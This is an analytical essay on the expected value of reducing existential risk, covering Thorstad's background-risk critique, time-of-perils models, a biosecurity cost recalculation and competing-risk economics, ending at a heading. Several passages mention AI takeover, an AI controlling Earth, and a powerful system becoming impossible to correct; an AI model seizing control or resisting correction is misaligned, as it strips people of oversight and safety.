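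But a value that is far from astronomical can still be very large. Lowering a 20 percent risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v, or 4 billion years of life. If that cost $400 billion, each year of life would cost $100, whereas a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 by Jones's figures. *High risk, low reward* accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

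### Growing value and longer protection

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, with more people or better lives. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. If it is worth N² times as much, the same cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². An appendix to *High risk, low reward* adds cubic growth, which might happen if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. The table gives the value of a 10 percent cut in this century's risk.

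| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v | 75 million v |

Growth helps the optimist far more than the pessimist, who doesn't expect humanity to reach the most valuable centuries. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth is realistic. Population models project a shrinking population, and expansion into space would have to begin soon to make much difference.

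A single large jump in value is harder for Thorstad to dismiss, because it requires neither endless growth nor any fall in the risk. Suppose new technology makes every century after this one worth 1,000v, with no growth after that. If the risk stays at 20 percent forever, surviving this century brings 4,000v in later value, and the 10 percent cut is worth 0.02 × 4,001v, or about 80v. Nobody knows, however, whether such a jump will happen.

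The protection could also last for longer than a century. On the Simple Model, removing all risk for N centuries is worth Nv. A project that cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century, for ever, is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

When r is 20 percent, permanently cutting it by 10 percent is worth only five-ninths of v, because each century still carries an 18 percent risk. A permanent 90 percent cut is worth 45v. Thorstad questions whether we can expect institutions founded today to keep lowering risk millions of years from now.

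### The time of perils

The escape that Thorstad finds most promising is the time of perils hypothesis. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the phrase, imagining that some civilisations learn to control their dangerous technologies and others destroy themselves first. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to a much lower level, s. The safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s to a humanity that reaches it, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

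fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is at most fv. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety.

Suppose extinction risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.01 percent a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by 10 percent lowers it to 18 percent, so humanity survives the century in an extra 2 percent of possible futures. Four-fifths of those extra futures also survive the second century, and each then has a safe future worth 9,999v. The cut is therefore worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or about 160v, which is 1,600 times the Simple Model's 0.1v. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, only 1.4 percent of the extra futures survive the other nineteen, and the cut is worth about 3v.

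| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The prose of both papers attaches the 160v to a later risk of 0.1 percent, but their formula and tables give 16v for that risk.)

The length of the dangerous period matters most because its effect compounds. Each extra century cuts the chance of reaching safety by a fifth, and after fifty centuries even the lowest later risk in the table makes no visible difference. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day. If one faces this danger for only a weekend, it makes sense to try hard to survive until Monday. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time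 left.

Uncertainty about the later risk favours safety work. If that risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent a century, the safe future is worth either 99v or 9,999v, for an average of 5,049v. A known risk of 0.02 percent would give about the same value, although the average of the two possible risks is 0.5 percent. To conclude that safety work is worth only a fraction of a century's value, a pessimist must be nearly certain that the later risk will stay high.

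### Less regular risks

In reality, the risk is unlikely to stay constant for exactly two centuries and then drop. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for Rethink Priorities, uses years instead of centuries and allows the risk and value of each year to vary in any way.

In the report's worked example, the risk of extinction is 0.2229 percent a year for the first century, or 20 percent over the whole century. It is then 0.01 percent a year until the world ends at year 10,000. Without action, the future is worth about 5,117 years of the present world. Halving the risk for the first five years prevents extinction in about 0.56 percent of futures, which is worth about 28.6 years (0.56 percent of 5,117).

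The next table shows results for a much smaller project, which lowers the risk by a relative 0.01% for five years. Each entry is the length of time in today's world that would be as valuable as the project.

| Path of the risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Growth up to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4 hours | 4 months | 180 years |
| One dangerous period | 3.2 days | 55,000 years | 8,600 years |
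| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days | 44,000 years | 7,000 years |
| Gradual decline to a low level | 4.6 hours | 7 months | 200 years |

A second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, so safety work now can be very valuable even if the present danger is not the last one, as long as the later ones are few. With the report's default settings, the gradual decline in risk gives barely more value than constant risk, so a decline has to be fast or large to matter much. The last column shows that a large enough rise in value can make safety work important even if the risk does not fall.

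How long a project's effect lasts also matters, up to a point. If there is one dangerous period and value is constant, extending the protection from five to 50 years multiplies the project's value by ten. Extending it from 50 to 500 years only a little more than doubles the value, since most of the extra years come after the danger has fallen. Muñoz Morán thinks that few effects last more than 50 years, because political change can undo them and someone else might have done the same work later.

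### Whether the risk will fall

Humanity's long survival is good evidence that extinction risk used to be low. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year, or about 0.01 percent a century. The 160v value assumes that risk falls to this level after the time of perils, which would require the dangers people create to disappear almost completely.

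The historical record can't show whether extinction risk will fall. A risk that jumped in the twentieth century and then stayed high would fit the past just as well as one that is about to fall. Thorstad adds that most pessimists think the risk is high now because technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise.

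Ord replies that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that wisdom can catch up. He compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. A civilisation could acquire them through better institutions even if individuals changed little.

Thorstad finds this too vague and tests two of the virtues. A united world would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 percent of the world's population. That might make reducing the risk twenty times as important to its government, but going from 20 to 0.01 percent requires a 2,000-fold reduction. More patient governments are possible, and some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations. But voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

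The calculation for unity leaves out its main benefit, which is that a united world would have no arms races. Ending those could reduce the danger by far more than the number of people under one government suggests. Thorstad is still right that Ord gives a reason for hope rather than a forecast, since nobody has shown that these virtues will arrive within two centuries instead of twenty.

Settling other planets is a weaker reason to expect safety. It would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. An engineered disease could travel on a spaceship, and a colony on Mars probably would not stop an AI that had taken control of the Earth. Distance might protect people spread over many star systems, but spreading that far is probably thousands of years away.

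### Wealth and the fall in risk

Pollution often rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air, a pattern economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner suggested that existential risk might follow the same path. As people grow richer, extra consumption does them less good and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety.

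Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for the time of perils but raises several objections. The early model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas engineered diseases and misaligned AI come from new technology. Safety research can also create risks. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way.

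The 2024 model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner answers the first objection by letting technology raise the hazard directly:

yearly hazard = d × A^α × x^β, and consumption = A × x.

A is the level of technology, and d, α and β are constants. People keep a share x of possible consumption and give up the rest for safety. If x stays the same, better technology makes the world more dangerous. But β is greater than α, so a society that used all its new wealth for safety could lower the hazard without becoming poorer.

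A planner who chooses x well will at first accept a rising hazard in return for higher consumption, and later give up more and more consumption for safety. Long-term survival is possible only if doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half. Otherwise, people keep accepting danger in return for wealth, and catastrophe is certain eventually. The authors cite evidence that the value of an extra dollar does fall fast enough.

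In their illustration, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, rises for another 25 years and then declines. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving all the danger it creates. The decline is slow, at about 0.4 percent a year in the long run, so the hazard would take roughly 18 centuries to fall to 0.01 percent a century.

This resembles the column for twenty dangerous centuries, where safety work is worth little, except that the danger shrinks the whole time instead of staying at 20 percent a century. The illustration implies a risk of about 13 percent this century. Cutting that risk by a tenth raises the chance of lasting survival by about one percentage point, which is worth more than 80v if natural disasters then end humanity after 870,000 years on average. Safety work can therefore be worth a lot even if the risk falls slowly, provided that it keeps falling.

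The growth model's weakest point is still its assumption of good policy, so it gives good reason to think that the risk could fall but much weaker reason to think that it will. Rival governments may develop dangerous technology because they fear each other, however rich their citizens are. Growiec and Prettner see persistent underinvestment in preventing extinction and recommend binding treaties on weapons and coordination on AI safety, neither of which the model's planner would need.

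### Faster growth and pauses

The newer version of the growth model, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), is mainly about the speed of growth. According to its abstract, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. (Gan cites a working paper dated 5 January 2026.) If existing technology is already dangerous, permanent stagnation leaves humanity exposed to it for ever, while growth may bring better protection and more willingness to pay for it.

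The authors distinguish this danger from transition risk, which comes from developing new technology and resembles the step hazard in Gan's model of a single lab. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if trying more new technologies at once makes each one more dangerous. The safest growth rate may then be limited, but it is still above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

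The business publication 2PM goes too far in treating this as an argument against pauses in technology. The 2024 version applies its main result only to a balanced acceleration of everything that affects the risk, and says that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the engineering of diseases may do more good. A short pause in AI development also differs greatly from permanent stagnation. In the 2024 illustration, an extra year at today's hazard lowers the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points. A pause would be worthwhile if it let safety researchers lower AI risk by more than that.

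### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

Both of Thorstad's papers set aside one argument for the time of perils, which is that advanced AI might end the period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. This is the most important argument for anyone who worries mainly about AI, and Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, wealth and space do not apply to it.

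A less extreme version does not need a single ruler. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that safe and powerful AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes. It might detect a new disease within hours, design a vaccine and check that governments were following an arms treaty. AI would then be the target risk this century and, if people made it safe, would lower the background risk in every later century.

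There are good reasons to doubt this. AI that does what its owners want would help them invent weapons, and rival governments might each own such an AI. Aligning one generation of AI does not guarantee that people will align the next, so the danger from AI could return. A system strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also be impossible to correct. Growiec and Prettner warn that if people permanently set an AI's values before they realise that rising consumption increases the risk, the AI may underestimate the danger and fail to act. Permanent rule by such a system might itself be an existential catastrophe.

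These objections make lasting safety less likely, but the expected value depends on how much less. Suppose the risk this century is 20 percent, all of it from AI. If humanity survives, there is some chance that AI lowers the later risk to 0.01 percent a century, and otherwise it stays at 20 percent forever.

| Chance that AI brings lasting safety | Value of a 10% cut in this century's risk |
|---|---|
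| 0% | 0.1v |
| 1% | 2.1v |
| 10% | 20v |
| 50% | 100v |

Even a 1 percent chance that AI brings lasting safety makes cutting this century's extinction risk about twenty times as valuable as in the Simple Model. Thorstad's low values therefore require near certainty that AI will not do so, and nothing in either paper supports such confidence. But lasting safety may be less likely than average in the futures where safety work prevents extinction, since these may also be more dangerous in other ways.

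Some people will also distrust a conclusion that depends on a 1 percent chance of an enormous future. They can value the same project by its benefits to people alive today, as Jones does for national spending.

### What a high AI risk implies

If the danger from AI is confined to this century, someone who thinks the risk is higher should value safety work more. With a later risk of 0.01 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is worth 50v if that risk is 5 percent, 200v if it is 20 percent and 750v if it is 75 percent. If the same risk instead persists for N centuries, the value of safety work peaks when the risk is about 1/N per century, which is 50 percent for two centuries and 20 percent for five. Above that level, a higher risk lowers the value because humanity is too unlikely to survive the rest of the period.

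Thorstad's argument applies most directly to people who expect every future generation of AI to be as dangerous as the first. They should not justify safety work by the millions of years it might save, since they don't expect humanity to last that long. Protecting people now alive can still justify a large budget, but safety work then competes on more equal terms with reducing poverty and disease.

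Most people who worry about AI are somewhere in between, and for them the choice of project matters as much as the size of the budget. If AI has a 10 percent chance of bringing lasting safety, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth 20v. Raising the chance of lasting safety from 10 to 11 percent is worth 80v, because the increase applies to the 80 percent of futures in which humanity survives anyway. Work on treaties, on limits to new weapons and on keeping AI systems correctable could therefore be a better investment than another method of preventing an early takeover, unless adding that one point to the chance of lasting safety costs more than four times as much as cutting this century's risk by two points.

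## Preventing one catastrophe among several: a $250 billion biosecurity programme

Most safety programmes reduce only one danger. Better disease surveillance might stop an engineered pandemic, but it can't prevent a nuclear war or an AI takeover, either of which could kill the people it had saved. For a disease surveillance programme, extinction from disease is the target risk, and everything else that could end humanity is background risk.

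*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates what $250 billion spent on health systems would achieve. Under its highest estimate of the danger, the programme would save future years of life for 12.5 cents each. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) corrects the calculation for background risk, which raises the cost to about $50 per year of life if the protection lasts forever and about $250 if it lasts one century.

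### The original estimate

The programme would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. The World Bank thought this would cost $1.9 to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost of a century of such protection at about $250 billion. They assumed that it would cut the risk of extinction from disease by only 1 percent of itself, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design the disease to defeat medical defences. Their formula is

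cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R).

C is the $250 billion and R is the 1 percent reduction. N is the number of extinctions from disease expected in a century without the programme, and L is the number of life-years lost in each. The figure for L, rounded to 10^16, assumes that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted.

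N is much harder to estimate, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three methods. Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference gave median estimates of 2 percent for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 and 0.05 percent for extinction from a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that these were informal guesses.

The second method starts from laboratory accidents. The firm Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent yearly chance that American research on dangerous viruses causes a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity. This gives an extinction risk of 0.00016 to 0.008 percent a century.

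The third method extrapolates from past attacks and wars. Terrorist attacks with biological and chemical weapons become about three times as rare with each tenfold increase in the death toll. Extending this pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people, and assuming that a tenth of those lead to extinction, gives an extinction risk of 0.014 percent a century. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.005 percent.

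With N at 2 percent, the programme prevents extinction in 0.02 × 0.01 of possible futures, or one in 5,000. Each of those futures contains 10^16 life-years, so the programme saves 2 trillion life-years on average, at 12.5 cents each. With the lowest laboratory estimate, each life-year costs about $1,600.

### Thorstad's correction

Each time the programme prevents an extinction, the original formula credits it with all 10^16 life-years, as if nothing else could end humanity for a million years. Thorstad replaces this with a total extinction risk, r, in every century. The part of r that comes from disease is b. Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century, so by the same reasoning as in the Simple Model, humanity can expect 10^12 × (1 − r)/r life-years without the programme. If the programme cuts b by 1 percent of itself in every century, r falls by 0.01b, which adds

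10^12 × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)] life-years.

Suppose b is 2 percent and r is 20 percent. Then 0.01b is 0.0002, and the programme adds 10^12 × 0.0002 / (0.2 × 0.1998), or about 5 billion life-years. At $250 billion, the programme costs about $50 per life-year, 400 times the original figure.

If the programme affects only the present century, which Thorstad thinks more realistic, it adds

10^12 × 0.01b / r life-years,

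which is 1 billion in this example, at $250 each. The programme still rescues one future in 5,000, but each rescued future now contains five centuries on average instead of 10,000.

The $250 figure is the better correction, because the $50 figure counts the benefits of protection in every century but the cost of protection only in the first. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion pays for one century. If protection in each later century also costs $250 billion, humanity can expect to pay about five times before it dies out, and the cost returns to $250 per life-year.

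Most of the increase from 12.5 cents per life-year comes from risks in later centuries, including disease. Nuclear weapons, AI and other dangers in this century add little. If the dangers are independent, an 18 percent risk this century from everything except disease lowers the programme's value by 18 percent. (Thorstad assumes for simplicity that two kinds of extinction never occur in the same century, so that model has no such loss.) If disease were the only danger, at 2 percent a century for ever, each rescued future would last 50 centuries on average and the programme would cost $25 per life-year, 200 times the original figure. The other dangers multiply that cost by a further ten.

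### Errors in the printed tables

Two errors in Thorstad's tables affect the results for the conference survey. The first is in the lower survey figure, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie give as 0.0005, or 0.05 percent. Thorstad copies it as 0.005 but keeps their cost of $5.00, which is correct for 0.0005; the cost for 0.005 would be $0.50. Thorstad's corrected columns use 0.005, so the costs printed as $200 and $1,000 should be $2,000 and $10,000. The error understates the cost of biosecurity by a factor of ten, which weakens Thorstad's own case.

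The second slip is in the results for a total risk of 1 percent, which cannot include a 2 percent risk from disease. According to a footnote, the calculation limits the disease risk to 1 percent. With that limit, the cost would be $25 per life-year if the programme affects only this century, but the table lists $13, the result for a 2 percent disease risk.

The next table gives the cost per life-year with both errors corrected.

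| Disease risk per century | Original formula | Total risk 20%, every century protected | Total risk 20%, this century only | Total risk 1%, this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (survey, engineered pandemic) | $0.125 | $50 | $250 | impossible |
| 0.05% (survey, natural pandemic) | $5 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $500 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% (past attacks and wars) | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
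| 0.00016% to 0.008% (laboratories) | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |

The first two rows are estimates of different dangers, so they are not the optimistic and pessimistic ends of one range. Someone who trusts the survey should add them, which gives a total close to the first row.

The choice of disease-risk estimate affects the cost at least as much as the correction for background risk. The cost changes by a factor of 12,500 between the highest and lowest estimates, while adding the background risk changes it by a factor of 2,000. The assumed 1 percent reduction is also a guess, and halving it would double every cost in the table.

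### Replies to Thorstad

At $250 per life-year, the programme is too expensive by Thorstad's benchmark of about $100, which is based on GiveWell's estimates for the best global health charities. It is very cheap compared with what governments of rich countries spend, which is often up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie were mainly comparing extinction with smaller biological threats. They calculated that the same programme would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year if it only prevented attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people. Preventing extinction still costs less per life-year after Thorstad's correction, except with the lower laboratory estimates. The correction therefore affects their conclusion about priorities within biosecurity less than it affects the figure of 12.5 cents.

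They had also calculated the cost for policymakers who care mostly about the near future. With a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the survey estimates give $770 to $30,000 per life-year. This is a harsher test than Thorstad's, because a 1 percent yearly discount reduces future benefits as much as a 63 percent risk of extinction per century would. Citing only the 12.5-cent figure leaves out this more cautious estimate from the original paper.

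The programme looks much better if the time of perils hypothesis is right. The table shows how the cost changes with the total risk after this century, assuming a 2 percent chance that disease ends humanity during this century.

| Total risk in each later century | Average length of a rescued future | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| None for a million years | 10,000 centuries | $0.125 |
| 0.01% | 6,300 centuries | $0.20 |
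| 1% | 100 centuries | $12.50 |
| 2% | 50 centuries | $25 |
| 20% | 5 centuries | $250 |

The programme beats the $100 benchmark if the later risk is below 8 percent a century. This is a weaker condition than the near-zero risk that the most extravagant claims about existential risk require. If there is an even chance that later centuries carry a 1 percent risk rather than 20 percent, the cost falls to about $24. But if the disease risk this century is only 0.05 percent, the later risk must be below 0.2 percent for the programme to beat the benchmark.

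The calculation also leaves out the programme's most likely benefit, preventing ordinary pandemics. The influenza of 1918 killed more than 50 million people. If one pandemic of that size occurs per century and the programme prevents a fifth of the deaths, it saves 10 million lives. At 50 years per life, that is 500 million life-years, or $500 per life-year, without counting extinction. Adding the billion life-years from Thorstad's corrected estimate lowers the cost to about $167 per life-year. A government could reasonably fund the programme for its effect on ordinary pandemics and treat the lower extinction risk as an additional benefit.

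Population decline would instead raise the cost per life-year. Thorstad cites projections by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which low birth rates limit all future births to 20 or 30 billion. Thirty billion lives of 80 years contain 2.4 trillion life-years, about half of what Thorstad's formula gives for a rescued future at 20 percent risk. The programme would then cost at least $500 per future life-year, even if humanity never faced another danger. It is far from certain that people will keep having small families for centuries, as the projections assume, or that the population will hold steady at 10 billion.

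### How reducing one danger raises the value of reducing another

Reducing background risk raises the value of biosecurity. Suppose work on AI safety and nuclear weapons permanently lowers the total risk from 20 to 10 percent a century, while the disease risk stays at 2 percent. The one-century biosecurity programme then costs $125 per life-year instead of $250. It reduces disease risk by the same amount as before, but if it prevents a catastrophe, humanity can then expect to survive twice as long.

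The basic formula, (1 − p)(1 − q)V, gives the same result. With two independent risks of 20 percent each and a future worth 100 units, the expected value is 64. Removing either risk raises it to 80, a gain of 16. Removing both raises it to 100, a gain of 36, which is 4 units more than the two separate gains combined.

The bonus is much smaller for projects of realistic size. If each project lowers the risk it targets from 20 to 19 percent, the projects are worth 0.8 units each and 1.61 together, so the bonus is less than 1 percent. A funder can therefore value two small projects separately, as long as neither changes the risk in later centuries.

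Health economists studied this effect long before anyone applied it to extinction. A cure for cancer is worth little to someone who is about to die of a heart attack. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, show that progress against one fatal disease raises what people would pay for progress against another, because more people live long enough to benefit.

Murphy and Topel then measured the effect for the United States. They estimated that a 10 percent cut in deaths from all causes would be worth $18.5 trillion to current and future Americans. $3.3 trillion of this exists only because mortality fell between 1970 and 2000, which made each person more likely to survive to the age at which a given disease threatens and left more people alive to benefit.

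They describe this as an 18 percent increase in the value of further progress, but $3.3 trillion is 18 percent of the new value. The increase is about 21 percent of the $15.3 trillion that the same progress would have been worth at 1970 death rates.

The effect is strongest for diseases of old age. It accounts for 22 percent of the current value of progress against heart disease but only 8 percent for car accidents, because accidents kill many young people, whose chances of living to that age had changed less. Similarly, removing an early catastrophic danger adds most to the value of work against later ones.

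People may also change their behaviour when one danger recedes. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that evaluators underestimate the effect of health programmes if they count only deaths from the targeted disease. Parents who expect a baby to die of tetanus have less reason to spend scarce money on protecting it from anything else, so a tetanus vaccine gives them more reason to do so.

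The study used data from the United Nations' Expanded Program on Immunization to test this. Vaccinating a pregnant woman against tetanus protects her newborn, but has no direct medical effect on the baby's weight. If vaccinated mothers have heavier babies, one possible explanation is that they took better care of themselves during pregnancy because the baby was more likely to live. The study found such an effect. An earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), describes the causes of death involved as linked by behaviour, not biology.

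Mothers who get vaccinated may also have taken better care of themselves anyway, and this is hard to rule out completely with survey data. Governments may respond differently from parents. A government that has just made AI safer might invest more in preventing pandemics because the future looks longer, or it might relax and invest less.

### What people would pay when they face several risks

The value of a life-year saved and a person's willingness to pay for it can respond differently to background risk. Someone who will probably die of another cause gets less from a safety measure, but also has less use for the money. *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Louis Eeckhoudt and James Hammitt, 2001) finds that, under standard assumptions, a competing risk of death lowers willingness to pay, as does a risk to the person's wealth.

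How much a competing risk matters depends on what happens to the money after death. Let q be the competing risk and h the value of a dollar left to heirs, compared with a dollar in the hands of the living person. If the target risk is small, willingness to pay is multiplied by

(1 − q) / [(1 − q) + qh].

With q at 20 percent and h at one half, this is 0.8/0.9, so willingness to pay falls by 11 percent. If the person cares nothing for heirs, h is zero and willingness to pay does not fall, because the competing risk reduces the chance that the safety measure helps and the chance that the person would have enjoyed the money by the same proportion. With an ordinary competing risk of 1 percent, the fall is only about half a percent even when h is one half.

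This offset mostly disappears for work on future catastrophes. People pay for that work by consuming less today, while they are certainly alive, and benefit only if nothing else kills them first. A 20 percent background risk then lowers willingness to pay by the full 20 percent, as it does in Jones's estimate.

### When the second catastrophe makes people poorer

All of these results concern dangers that kill people. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies catastrophes that destroy part of people's consumption but leave them alive. For these catastrophes, background risk can have the opposite effect.

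In the simplest example, people consume 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit later if no catastrophe struck. Two catastrophes are certain to strike before then unless society prevents them. Each halves later consumption, so a quarter is left if both strike. People's well-being in each period is −1/consumption, so losses hurt more the poorer they already are. Society can prevent a catastrophe by giving up a fixed share of consumption in both periods.

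Suppose first that only one catastrophe threatens. If it strikes, total well-being is −1 − 2 = −3. If society prevents it by giving up a share w of its consumption, total well-being is −2/(1 − w). The two are equal when w is one third, so that is the most society would give up to prevent the catastrophe.

If a second catastrophe also strikes, well-being is −1 − 4 = −5. Preventing one of the two leaves −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40 percent. Willingness to pay to prevent the first catastrophe therefore rises from 33 to 40 percent when the second is added. Preventing both is worth 60 percent, since −2/(1 − 0.6) = −5. This is less than the 80 percent obtained by adding the two separate values.

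The second catastrophe leaves people with less consumption, so halving it destroys fewer dollars, but each of those dollars matters more to them. On balance, this raises the value of preventing the first catastrophe if relative risk aversion is greater than 1, which means that doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates of relative risk aversion between 2 and 5 from finance and macroeconomics. The table repeats their example with other values.

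| Relative risk aversion | Preventing one, no other danger | Preventing one, second danger remains | Preventing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 23% | 44% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 37% | 46% | 66% |

Paying to prevent one catastrophe reduces what society would pay to prevent another. If each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption to prevent, and people would pay 40 percent to prevent any one of them alone, the best choice is to prevent exactly one. After paying for the first, society is poorer and has less to fear, so it would pay only 33 percent of its remaining consumption to prevent the second, which is less than the cost.

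With more than two catastrophes, the best choices can be stranger still. In a fuller model where catastrophes arrive at random, Martin and Pindyck find that society should choose the set with the highest score:

score = (1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂) …].

For a risk aversion of 2, B is 1/(1 − w) − 1 and K is 1/(1 − τ) − 1, where w is the share of consumption that people would pay to prevent a catastrophe and τ is the share that preventing it costs. Suppose preventing the worst catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while preventing each of two lesser ones is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the worst, which scores 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing only the two lesser ones scores 1.41.

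They also apply the model to seven real dangers, using numbers they call speculative. Eliminating bioterrorism would cost 3 percent of consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, people would pay 4.7 percent to eliminate it, and it belongs in the best set of dangers to eliminate. At a risk aversion of 4, they would pay 7.9 percent, but society should spend the money on viruses, climate, nuclear terrorism and floods instead.

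The $250 billion programme would not noticeably reduce anyone's ability to pay for AI safety. Spread over a century, it would cost $2.5 billion a year, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of American GDP. Two programmes on the scale of Jones's largest estimates would compete for funding much more.

### Why the results are compatible

In Thorstad's model, the second danger leaves no one to benefit from preventing the first, whereas in Martin and Pindyck's the beneficiaries survive it and are in greater need. The same difference explains why Freeman and Groom would discount pandemic preparedness at a lower rate than ordinary projects.

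But Martin and Pindyck's later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), seems to contradict this. It adds pandemics that kill part of the population and leave the survivors as rich as before, and it finds that people would give up 10 percent or more of consumption to avoid major pandemics. Each kind of danger also raises willingness to pay to avoid the other, so even a background risk of death makes it more valuable to prevent an economic disaster.

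This follows from how they value a death. They put the value of a statistical life at about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, a death is then as bad as that person losing seven eighths of their consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5 percent of the population is as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption.

The model still counts the dead as consuming that eighth, which the paper interprets as bequests and other transfers. A later economic disaster reduces it further, so the model counts preventing that disaster as a benefit to people who have already died. This shortcut may be tolerable for a pandemic that kills a few percent of the population, because others inherit their wealth, but it makes no sense for extinction, because nobody is left to inherit.

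### AI risk beside pandemics and war

Pandemics and wars can raise or lower the value of AI safety work, depending on their effects and on what the AI would do. The table gives an example of each combination.

| What the safety work prevents | Other danger kills everyone | Other danger makes people poorer |
|---|---|---|
| AI that kills everyone | Value falls by 20% if the other danger has a 20% chance | Value falls by 22% if consumption is sure to halve |
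| AI that halves consumption | Willingness to pay falls from 33% to 31% of consumption if the other danger has a 20% chance | Willingness to pay rises from 33% to 40% if consumption is sure to halve |

The top right entry uses the well-being function from Jones's 2025 model, in which a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of today's consumption. If a war halved consumption, the same function would value a year at 3.5. Life after the war would be less pleasant, so saving it would be worth somewhat less, which agrees with Eeckhoudt and Hammitt's result for risks to wealth. A 20 percent chance of such a war would lower the value by about 4 percent.

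The increase from 33 to 40 percent therefore applies to economic harm from AI, such as an attack on banks or power grids. People who had just been through a ruinous pandemic or war would have more reason to prevent such harm, because a second loss would hurt them more. Most of the AI safety work valued so far aims to prevent extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and the top row fits that work better.

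Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 0.1 percent for nuclear war and about 3 percent for engineered pandemics. Together these two risks lower the value of preventing an AI catastrophe by only about 3 percent, much less than the uncertainty in any estimate of what AI safety work achieves. Only dangers that persist for many centuries reduce that value greatly. A funder choosing between AI safety and biosecurity can therefore mostly ignore how each affects the other's value this century, and should ask which is more likely to make later centuries safer.

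## A $1 million grant whose effects may later be cancelled: Tarsney's test

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether a donor with $1 million should spend it on public health or on preventing an existential catastrophe.

GiveWell's figures suggest that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so a $1 million grant saves about 333 lives. If each life saved is worth 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years in full health), the grant yields 10,000 QALYs at $100 each. Thorstad also uses $100 per QALY as his benchmark for biosecurity. The other grant pays for research on pandemics that could end humanity. Tarsney counts only the benefits it produces more than a thousand years from now, and it is the better grant if those exceed 10,000 QALYs.

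### Events that cancel the difference

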